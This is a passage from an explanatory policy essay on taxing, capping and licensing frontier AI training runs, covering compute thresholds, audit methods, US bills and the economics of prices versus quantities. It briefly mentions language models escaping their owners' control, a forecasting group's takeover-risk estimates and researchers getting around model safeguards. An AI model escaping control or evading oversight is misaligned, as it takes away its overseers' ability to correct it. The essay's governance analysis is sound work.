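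The second line of the formula is its best feature because it keeps developers from lowering their tax by splitting training into stages. Suppose a developer trains a model on half the data and later trains it on the rest. The developer owes the fee for half the data for the first stage, then the full fee minus what the first stage already covered. Once the model is large enough to be taxed, the two bills add up to the tax on a single run, and the developer gets the exemption only once. The proposal also defines a new model as one that starts from random or constant parameters, so changing one number in an old model doesn't erase its tax history.

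### A rate that rises with size

Brian Slesinsky suggested taxing each call that a program makes to a language model, to discourage people from leaving models running unsupervised in loops. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a fixed charge per call gives customers a reason to get more out of each call, with longer prompts, longer answers and the most capable model available. Developers would respond by training larger models, which he considers the most dangerous thing they could do.

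He would tax training runs instead, with the tax rising "ideally in super-linear fashion" with model size, compute and data. People would then use smaller models for everyday work. If governments also wanted to tax use, he would make that tax proportional to compute, so that nobody could pay less by packing more into one call.

He also thinks a training tax would be easier to enforce. Taxing all use would require finding language models on private computers, including any that have escaped their owners' control, and a tax office works far too slowly to do that. A large training run is easier to find. As a last resort, officials can check whether anyone paid tax on a model already in use, though this check works only for models that outsiders know about.

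Mowshowitz gives no rate. The simplest tax with the property he wants is proportional to the square of the run's size:

tax = k × C²

where C is training compute and k sets the level. Suppose k is such that the hypothetical run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP pays $135 million, which doubles its cost. A run twice as large would pay $540 million on a cost of $270 million, and one half as large would pay $34 million on a cost of $67.5 million.

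If the first developer to reach a new capability adds a hundred times as much danger as each follower, a tax proportional to the square of training compute comes closer to matching the harm than a flat rate does. A follower that uses a tenth of the leader's compute pays a hundredth as much tax. If the follower's run is as large as the leader's, both pay the same, so the squared rate is no improvement over a flat one.

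The weakness of any such rate is that developers can split the run:

tax on one run of size C = k × C²

tax on two runs of half the size = 2 × k × (C/2)² = ½ × k × C²

A developer that splits the run in two pays $67.5 million in total instead of $135 million, and one that splits it into ten pays $13.5 million. Two small models are usually worse than one large one, so splitting sometimes has a drawback. But a developer can also split a run by stopping halfway, saving the parameters and resuming later, at almost no cost. The subtraction in the data tax formula closes that loophole by charging a quarter of k × C² for the first half and the remaining three-quarters for the second.

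It is harder to stop a developer from training parts of a model separately and combining them, or from using one model to write the training data for another. The law then has to specify how much of the first model's compute counts toward the second. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting everything that contributes directly to the finished model's parameters, with a list of exceptions. It also warns that every such definition gives developers a reason to invent methods that fall just outside it.

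### All research compute, under a cap

If a developer is taxed on its total training for the year, it can't lower its tax bill by splitting a run. Felipe Calero proposes a tax of this kind as part of a larger scheme in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026). Calero is unsure whether slowing down will ever be desirable. The scheme is for a government that has seen either strong evidence of catastrophic risk or AI research that has begun to speed itself up faster than society can adapt.

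Each company would face a yearly limit on its research compute, and a separate limit would apply to any single training run. Below the yearly limit, a tax would start well above the amount of compute small companies use and rise more and more steeply. Calero wants the hard limits for dangers that may appear suddenly, such as a model that its developer can't control, and the tax for harms that grow gradually. A tax lets companies continue their most valuable research, whereas a limit stops whatever research they have left when they reach it.

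Calero suggests no rates, so the rates below are invented. Each rate applies to the cost of the compute in its band, priced at about $225 million per 10^26 FLOP, as in the hypothetical run.

| Research compute in a year | Tax rate within the band |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 0 |
| 2 to 4 × 10^26 | 25% |
| 4 to 8 × 10^26 | 100% |
| Above 8 × 10^26 | Not allowed |

A company that uses 6 × 10^26 FLOP spends $1.35 billion on compute and pays $563 million in tax, or 42 per cent of that spending. A smaller rival that uses 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP pays $28 million, or 5 per cent. If the larger company splits into three, each with a third of the research, none of them owes any tax. Calero accepts that the scheme works only if the government counts the compute of related companies together.

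The limit on single runs stops a company from using its whole allowance on one run, which in this example could be 13 times the size of the hypothetical one. Calero would also raise a company's allowance if regulators approved its evidence that it could handle faster progress safely, which would give companies a commercial reason to do safety research.

Calero argues against a six-month pause like the one the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for after GPT-4. Extra time is worth most just before a dangerous capability arrives, when researchers can experiment on models that are close to having it, and a pause that ends earlier adds no time then. Chips and algorithms also keep improving during the pause, so developers can make a larger jump when it ends. A tax makes this jump somewhat smaller, because companies will pay more to train models as research becomes more valuable. For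 the same reason, the tax slows them less each year unless the government raises it.

Calero also admits that limits on each company hold back the leaders and let followers catch up. Another version limits the share of each developer's compute that can go to research on capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate very roughly that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay runaway AI research by a year. But a developer that doubles its data centres would also double its research allowance.

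### Where the tax starts

Whatever the rate, most proposals exempt small runs, and the line between small and large doesn't stay put. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that pace:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ 6^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about 1.3 years (log 10 ÷ log 6). The table shows how two taxes that both start at $100 million would apply to a single capability over time.

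| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | Flat tax per operation | Tax on the square of run size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| 1.3 | 10^25 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.8 million | $77,000 |

So the steeper tax shrinks much faster, even though it looks stricter. If efficiency improves only fourfold a year, the tenfold fall takes 1.7 years instead of 1.3, which makes little difference. With an exemption at 10^25 FLOP, both taxes would fall to zero before the second year.

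Revenue from the leading runs will not necessarily fall, because developers have mostly used efficiency gains to train larger models. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Models that only match an earlier frontier would go untaxed, and many more developers can now train them.

This seems to have already happened at the most common threshold, 10^26 FLOP. In an Anthropic announcement from December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the figure includes post-training. A tax starting at 10^26 FLOP would not have applied to most of the models that one of the leading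 developers released that year.

The threshold might still have covered the most capable models. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows for exceptions, namely Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 to train and that newer methods could reach the same level with a third of that, which would be right at the threshold.

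Since June 2026, Anthropic has advised governments to set the threshold for regulating large developers at 10^25 instead. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as accepting that this may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. *Training Compute Thresholds* had recommended that the European Union raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower one would cover more models than officials could properly evaluate. This reason is weaker for a tax, because checking a tax return is less work than testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

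The European study also considers a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known run. This keeps the tax on the leaders, but the threshold rises as their runs grow. A government that wants to tax a fixed level of capability would instead have to divide the threshold by six every year. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly a million dollars of computing at today's prices. Universities and start-ups would then have to file returns.

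A tax could be based on a measurement of the model itself instead of the compute used to train it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Better algorithms lower the loss just as more compute does, so efficiency gains wouldn't weaken such a limit. But pre-training loss doesn't reflect post-training, and Kaplan thinks a limit based on loss would need to be combined with other measures. A developer also can't know the exact loss before the run, so it couldn't calculate its tax in advance.

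### What legislators have proposed

American politicians have proposed many AI taxes in 2026, but none of those described by Thomson Reuters or by Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) would tax training.

Senator Ron Wyden's draft comes closest in size. It would tax the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in the United States and stop them from deducting the full cost of new equipment in the first year. A developer that rents chips for a training run would presumably pay some of this tax through higher rent. A company that trains in its own data centre pays no rent, so there may be no receipt to tax unless the law treats internal use as a sale.

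Two of the proposals would tax the energy that data centres use. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an excise tax, and Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced a bill that would charge data centres above one megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour. The hypothetical run takes 67 million chip-hours. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, the run uses 94 million kilowatt-hours and the tax is about $940,000. That is 0.7 per cent of the run's cost, too little to change any developer's plans. Yet Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, about three times the estimated yield of a 10 per cent tax on the final training runs of five leading developers.

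Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens at a rate tied to the unemployment rate and spend the money on jobs in fields such as childcare and construction. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, wants to pay for apprenticeships with a token tax on commercial uses of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders's wealth fund would take shares in AI companies regardless of how much they train.

Ramzanali's list of 34 taxes covers data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and the tax system in general, but it doesn't include a tax on training runs. The nearest item is a "data tax" that AI developers, online platforms and data brokers would pay. The proposed taxes on cloud computing and chips would apply to training as well as to other uses.

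It makes sense that these politicians don't propose a training tax, since they mainly want revenue and it would raise little. Electricity, receipts and tokens are also easier to tax because somebody already meters or invoices them.

### Checking what developers declare

A developer that pays by the operation has a reason to report fewer of them. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends asking for two separate counts. One comes from the hardware:

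operations = chips × hours × maximum speed × share of the maximum achieved

The other is six times parameters times tokens. If they disagree, the auditor investigates.

A hardware count can miss substantial under-reporting because chips usually work at anywhere from 15 to 35 per cent of their maximum during training. The hypothetical run reaches 6 × 10^25 FLOP with its chips at 25 per cent. If the developer declared 3 × 10^25, the implied rate would be 12.5 per cent, which is below the usual range and should attract attention. Declaring 4 × 10^25 would imply a believable 17 per cent. A developer that achieves 35 per cent could report 15 per cent and hide more than half of its operations, unless the auditor can also see the model's size and its training data.

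Irwin and colleagues propose that, under a tax on tokens, the government charge a standard amount for each type of model when an auditor can't verify a company's figures, similar to Norway's "norm taxes". A training tax could do the same by assuming that chips ran at 35 per cent of their maximum unless the developer opened its records to prove otherwise. A tax on chip-hours wouldn't depend on how hard the chips ran, but officials would need a table for converting one kind of chip into another.

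The European study also suggests investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. But an honest developer with better training methods would look the same as one that under-reports its compute. Anthropic would be among the first to come under suspicion, because it believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家.

The study proposes finding undeclared training runs through identity checks on large cloud customers, a register of big computing clusters, and protection for employees who report violations. According to the study, officials probably could not check everything without new legal powers or international agreements.

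Taxing all research compute, as Calero proposes, needs a more intrusive audit. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe one in the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each developer logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or program responsible. For research jobs, it also keeps the code and data. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The developer publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it has classed as harmless, and an outside auditor checks the result. In their example, research on capabilities takes 64 per cent of a developer's compute, serving customers takes 19 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle.

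A developer trying to evade the tax would label research computing as something else. Calero would count any computing that the company controls and whose results benefit its research, and suggests a rough check by subtracting the compute used for customers from the company's total. But some customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations, so the logs can't show what the chips assigned to them were doing. A developer could also buy computing from someone else and not report it.

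Dean and Larsen think a determined company could defeat the basic version of their audit, but they believe further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, it would have come to about $530 million for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as the rough estimate for all of its final training runs. That error is tolerable for a tax on total research, but it is large enough to hide the training of a frontier model.

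For that reason Calero keeps a separate limit on single runs. The hypothetical run would occupy about 31,000 chips for three months, which is much harder to pass off as serving customers than thousands of small experiments. Developers may voluntarily give auditors some of the access they would need. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it divides its compute, and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal systems and data to monitor such figures.

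## How a licence to train would work

A licensing authority has to decide before a training run starts, whereas a tax office can correct a return after the run has finished. The model doesn't exist yet, so the authority can only judge the developer's plans, its security and how its earlier models performed in tests.

### Applying for permission

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on the most powerful AI, proposes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* that governments turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence.

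| Licence | Who needs it | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning a run above 10^25 FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that proves too dangerous |
| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second | Tracking of hardware and identity checks on customers |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | That their changes comply with safety rules; approval is automatic if capability hardly rises |

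Under ControlAI's proposal, the plan required for a training licence would have to match what leading developers promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They said they would set limits on risk in advance and, in the extreme case, not develop a model at all if they couldn't keep within those limits.

At the prices assumed for the hypothetical run, 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million. The run uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would need a licence. The threshold for data centres, 10^17 operations a second, is much lower. About 100 of Nvidia's H800 chips can reach it, and at a quarter of their maximum speed they would take almost 13 years to complete 10^25 FLOP. The low threshold makes it harder for a developer to spread one run over many small sites, but it would also cover university clusters and many ordinary companies.

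If the regulator refuses, the developer can't start. ControlAI sets no deadline for the decision and describes no appeal. A deadline matters because delay could be expensive. The hypothetical run occupies about 31,000 chips, which cost $1.5 million a day at $2 per chip per hour. If they stood idle for a month, the wait would cost $45 million, a third of the price of the run. The developer would probably use them for research or for customers instead, so the cost would be lower.

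After training, a safety board could still order a developer to shut down a model or an application. Four prohibitions would apply even to models below the thresholds. Developers could not build AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, can escape its environment, or improves other AI systems. They also could not build a system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that it won't use its dangerous capabilities. A developer that broke these rules could lose its licences and its models, and face prosecution.

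The ban on AI improving AI would be hard to apply, because a literal reading would outlaw the routine practice of using one model to write training data for another. The safety case is a better idea because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, but before training it has to rest on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains why such forecasts are unreliable. A model's average error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, but its ability to do particular things doesn't improve as smoothly.

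A regulator could ease this problem by licensing a run in stages. The developer would stop at, say, a third of the planned compute, and the regulator would test the partly trained model before approving the rest. Stopping and resuming costs little, and the test would provide some of the evidence that Guerreiro and colleagues want from a limited trial, without exposing the public to the model. The test wouldn't reveal abilities that appear only near the end of training or in post-training.

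### What the law requires now

Neither the European Union nor California requires a developer to get permission before training a model. Both use training compute to decide which developers must meet other requirements.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can continue training while the Commission reviews the notice. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have the model withdrawn from the European market.

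According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, the Act's count of compute includes synthetic data and fine-tuning before release, which most estimates leave out.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach. These developers must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so the law mostly holds them to their own commitments. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the hypothetical run.

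Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think a threshold on the model is the wrong trigger. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. They also argue that a legal definition of training compute would have to settle whether the repeated part of a run counts twice if the run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether all use counts as training if a model keeps learning while customers use it. American states could settle these questions differently, and the same model would then fall under the law in some states but not others.

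Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative is to regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on research or compute, much as governments regulate banks and insurers. This also covers dangers that no single model creates, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems. They don't say whether the rules should include a licence, but a spending threshold would suit one. The authority would license the developer once and inspect it regularly, rather than deciding on every training run. The disadvantage is that a developer that spends little can still be capable. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have covered OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025, but not Z.ai or MiniMax, which spent far less.

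### What the American proposals would block

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What the government could block | Who tests | Who is behind it |
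|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model, though without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Lori Trahan, Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval | Independent organisations | Adam Schiff, Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | A release that looks unacceptably dangerous; growth in capabilities or inputs beyond set bounds | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
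| Amodei's plan | Risky training; early use of a much stronger model to build the next one | Outside testers and evaluators inside the companies | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic |

MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a true licence, but for releasing models rather than training them. A developer could train any model and use it internally without a licence. The bill would therefore not cover dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the model or its use to speed up the developer's own research.

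The SAFE AI Act comes closer to a training licence. Evaluators would test models before the developer uses them internally and again before release. CAISI, the government's existing evaluation office, could also set bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is the most obvious input, so CAISI could presumably limit the size of training runs without a further law. The outline in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the bills but see its timetable as the biggest problem, because the emergency power would start almost at once while most other provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

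Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 30 November 2026) goes further in proposing controls on training itself. He calls for mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, and government control over the pace of frontier AI development. The government could block a risky training run, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. He still opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

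Anthropic's CEO has hardened his position over the year. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted President Trump's executive order to require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order created a voluntary scheme and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Yet Hashim and colleagues write in December that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Mills offers a partial explanation, reporting that the Commerce Department, also in June, told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The administration seems more willing to use licensing in practice than to endorse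 it in principle.

Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and Republicans in Congress have mostly followed, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Trump could still veto a bill. The FRONTIER Act began in July with Republican sponsors. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes a version that would have replaced the patchwork of state rules. Jay Obernolte, who led that version, has not sponsored the revised one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan also met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

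Safety campaigners object instead to letting companies write the standards. A September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), calls for binding standards set by the government and compulsory, independent audits. Its signatories include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports.

A test amounts to a licence only if the developer must wait when the regulator runs late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate every frontier model before release but can't block it, and the developer may release the model if CAISI misses a deadline. With its small budget, CAISI could miss deadlines often.

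### Restricting how developers use their compute

A government could also control the share of compute a developer may spend on training runs, without regulating each run. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively proposes several such rules. The crudest is a temporary pause, during which developers would have to spend all their compute on serving customers.

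After that, the group suggests minimum shares of the compute budget, perhaps 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to spend $6.2 billion on customers in the first half of 2026, more than twice what it did, leaving only about $445 million to make models more capable. That is probably less than its final training runs alone cost, so the rules would be far stricter than most of the taxes proposed so far.

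Officials can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and much work does both. The group would therefore rely on publication for much of the enforcement, requiring developers to publish the code and results of everything they count towards the safety share. A developer that counted capabilities research towards the share would pay for all of it, while its competitors would also benefit. But developers may also keep their best methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The group would start the share at about 5 per cent and raise it if the arrangement worked.

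The customer share needs protection too. Otherwise a developer could rent compute to a friendly company, which would use it to generate training data and sell that data back to the developer. The group would forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations.

The group acknowledges that fixed shares also slow progress most while models are still fairly weak, although extra time would be more useful later, when the danger is greater and better AI systems can help with safety research. An alternative rule would let developers use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would constrain developers heavily if AI research sped up sharply, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the frontier. Otherwise it would constrain them little, which might make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that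 AI will soon improve itself. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as research.

The group would prefer a ceiling on risk, if a government could run it competently. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each developer's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming months, and the government would require that chance to stay below a limit such as 1 per cent a month. A developer could then move faster by making its systems safer.

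That number is alarmingly high. Three companies that each ran a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months would together have a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe (1 − 0.99^54). This is close to the group's own example, in which racing ahead carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover and the ceiling reduces it to around 40 per cent. For comparison, the group notes that American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The risk estimates would also be judgements, so companies could try to influence them and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Rules on compute shares are harder to abuse because they are the same for everyone.

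### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

A tax sets the price of training and lets developers choose the amount, while a limit sets the amount and lets the market set the price of permission to train. If a government knew exactly what training was worth to developers, it could get the same result from either, because every limit would have an equivalent tax. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does less damage when the government has to guess that value.

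Suppose the government wants ten frontier runs a year, and sets either a limit of ten or a tax meant to produce ten. Developers do the most profitable runs first, and each further run is worth $20 million less to them than the one before. Every run then turns out to be worth $40 million more than the government expected. Developers still do ten runs under the limit, but they do twelve under the tax, because the value of a further run takes two more runs to fall by $40 million. The ideal number depends on how fast the harm grows as developers do more runs.

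| | Each further run does $5 million more harm than the last | Each further run does $180 million more harm than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal number of runs | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| Runs under the tax | 12 | 12 |
| Runs under the limit | 10 | 10 |
| Loss to society from the tax | $2 million | $324 million |
| Loss to society from the limit | $32 million | $4 million |

The losses are the same if runs turn out to be worth $40 million less than expected. In general,

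advantage of the tax over the limit = σ² × (c − h) ÷ 2c²

where c is the fall in value from one run to the next, h is the rise in harm, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about what runs are worth. The tax is better when c is larger than h. When harm climbs steeply and the value of training is nearly flat, the government should fix the quantity. A small mistake in the tax rate would then produce a lot of extra training, just where extra training does the most damage.

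For AI, the result depends on whether the policy fixes the number of training runs or the size of the largest one. In the earlier example of ten runs that reach the same capability, the first does by far the most harm. Harm per run falls, so h is negative and the formula favours a tax. But harm may rise suddenly as the largest run gets bigger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and that the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The article argues that all-or-nothing results are often what people care about, and whether a model can break into a power grid seems to be one of them.

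This suggests a limit on the size of single runs and a tax on the total, roughly the combination Calero proposes. But a sudden jump in harm supports a limit only if the regulator has some idea of where the jump is. If a dangerous ability might appear anywhere between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, the expected harm rises gradually over that range, and a limit at any one point looks arbitrary.

Weitzman's formula also assumes that the government's error about the value of training is unrelated to its error about the harm, which is doubtful for AI. A new method that makes training more profitable probably also makes the resulting models more dangerous, because the same abilities make a model both valuable and harmful. Developers facing a fixed tax would then train more in the years when society wanted less. The economist Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that this kind of link favours limits over taxes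 and can outweigh the comparison of slopes.

Two other assumptions in Weitzman's model make the case for a limit look stronger than it is. The first is that the government sets its rule once, when a real government could raise the tax every few months as it learned more. The second is that harm comes from one period's activity, when models and methods remain available after a training run. One more run this year may only bring a danger forward by a few weeks, in which case the harm curve for each year is less steep than it looks.

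Most licences aren't quantity limits of the kind Weitzman compared with taxes. ControlAI's regulator, for example, would approve every developer with a good enough plan, however many there were. Such a licence controls how developers train without capping how much they train. Its advantage over a tax is that it can treat careful and reckless developers differently, which neither the taxes nor the limits in Weitzman's comparison do.

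### Tradable permits

Under a tradable permit scheme, the government would issue a fixed total of allowances, and each company would need enough to cover its computing. Companies with spare allowances could sell them at a market price. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such a scheme for AI computing, based on the carbon markets in Europe, China and California. The proposal is meant to reduce emissions and help universities and smaller companies. The paper's model mostly concerns serving customers, not training, but the mechanism would be the same for both.

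The simplest way to hand them out is "grandfathering":

allowance = γ × past computing

where γ is a fraction below one. Suppose five developers each used 2 × 10^26 FLOP for training last year and γ is 0.8. Together they receive 8 × 10^26. If another 10^25 FLOP is worth $40 million to one developer and $25 million to another, the second sells to the first at a price in between. The total stays the same and the more valuable research goes ahead. A regulator that simply gave each company its own limit would lose that gain.

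Carbon schemes more often use "benchmarking", in which a company's allowance rises with its output and the regulator fixes only the pollution allowed per unit. This rewards efficient producers and gives companies less reason to move abroad. But it doesn't cap the total, so it would be little use to a government worried about the amount of frontier training.

If developers could trade training allowances, one developer could buy most of them and use them all on a single enormous run. A trading scheme would therefore need a separate limit on the size of any one run, like the one in Calero's scheme. Concentration matters less in carbon trading, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

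Bornstein and Bedi want the scheme to make companies get more from each operation. Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that came close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost after American export rules restricted its access to chips. Such efficiency is good for emissions but awkward for anyone who fears capable models, because a cap on compute encourages the research that makes the cap less effective. A tax on compute has the same side effect.

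### Who gains from a licence

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the companies it regulates. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). People who make this charge suspect a leading developer of asking for rules that it can afford but its challengers can't.

The economics behind this is sound. Suppose an application costs $10 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork. That adds 7 per cent to the cost of the $135 million run, but 44 per cent to the cost of a run just above ControlAI's threshold. A limit on the number of runs would help incumbents more. If a tax of $100 million a run would hold developers to ten runs a year, ten free licences would together be worth $1 billion to the companies that received them. Grandfathered permits have the same flaw, because the companies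 that trained most in the past receive the most permits. An auction would return that money to the public, though it would favour the companies with the most cash.

Supporters of licensing reply that the rules would apply to very few companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* lists this as one of the main advantages of a high threshold, because universities and small firms don't spend millions of dollars on a training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten, and the original FRONTIER Act set lighter duties for smaller ones. A threshold high enough to exempt every challenger burdens only the leaders, which is the opposite of what critics who warn of regulatory capture expect. But a challenger is exempt only until it catches up, and as chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller companies every year.

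Both sides can cite Anthropic's lobbying. Anthropic advised starting regulation at 10^25 FLOP, which would cover more of its competitors but also more of its own models. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. If so, Anthropic was seeking too little regulation rather than too much. That can also be capture, since a weak federal law may use up the political will for a stronger one.

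A fast track could spare smaller developers some of the cost. ControlAI proposes automatically approving applications that don't make a licensed model significantly more capable. But someone would first have to test whether the model's capabilities had increased, and for a small company that testing may be the expensive part.

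## How much less a taxed developer would train

A tax raises the cost of a training run, and so do the lawyers and tests that a licence requires. How much the developer shrinks the run in response depends mostly on how quickly the extra earnings from making a model bigger fall as the model grows.

### A developer choosing how much to train

Suppose a developer expects a model trained with compute C to earn A × C^a. Here A stands for the size of the market, and a, a number between 0 and 1, for how well extra compute pays. If a is 0.5, a run four times as large earns twice as much. An operation costs p, and the government adds a tax at rate t. The developer picks C to maximise

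profit = A × C^a − p × (1 + t) × C

It keeps adding compute until the last operation earns just what it costs:

a × A × C^(a−1) = p × (1 + t)

Solving for C gives

C = [a × A ÷ (p × (1 + t))]^(1/(1−a))

so the tax multiplies the chosen compute by (1 + t)^(−1/(1−a)).

With a = 0.5, a 50 per cent tax cuts compute by 56 per cent, to 1.5^−2, or 0.44, of its untaxed level. On this model, a developer that freely chose the hypothetical $135 million run must have expected it to earn $270 million. With the tax, it buys $60 million of compute, pays $30 million in tax and expects to earn $180 million. Its expected profit falls from $135 million to $90 million.

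| Value of a | Cut at a 10% tax | Cut at a 50% tax | Cut at a 200% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13% | 44% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 56% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 27% | 74% | 97% |

Nobody has published a good estimate for frontier models of *a*, the power to which earnings rise with training spending. The nearest substitutes are estimates for patents. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, draw on earlier studies in which patents rise with research spending to the power of 0.5 at very large American companies and about 0.67 at smaller firms. Patents aren't earnings, but 0.5 is a reasonable starting point.

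Better algorithms make up for a 56 per cent cut in training compute within months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the developer needs log 2.25 ÷ log 6 = 0.45 years, a little over five months, to get the same capability from the smaller run. It then reaches every later level of capability about five months late. If its spending on compute also grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has, the delay is about three months.

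### Two things the model leaves out

Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a tax on all research compute makes those experiments more expensive too. If the pace of improvement rises with the square root of research compute, a 56 per cent cut slows the pace by a third, from sixfold to 3.3-fold a year. The delay then grows by four months for every year the tax lasts, reaching nine months after one year and thirteen after two.

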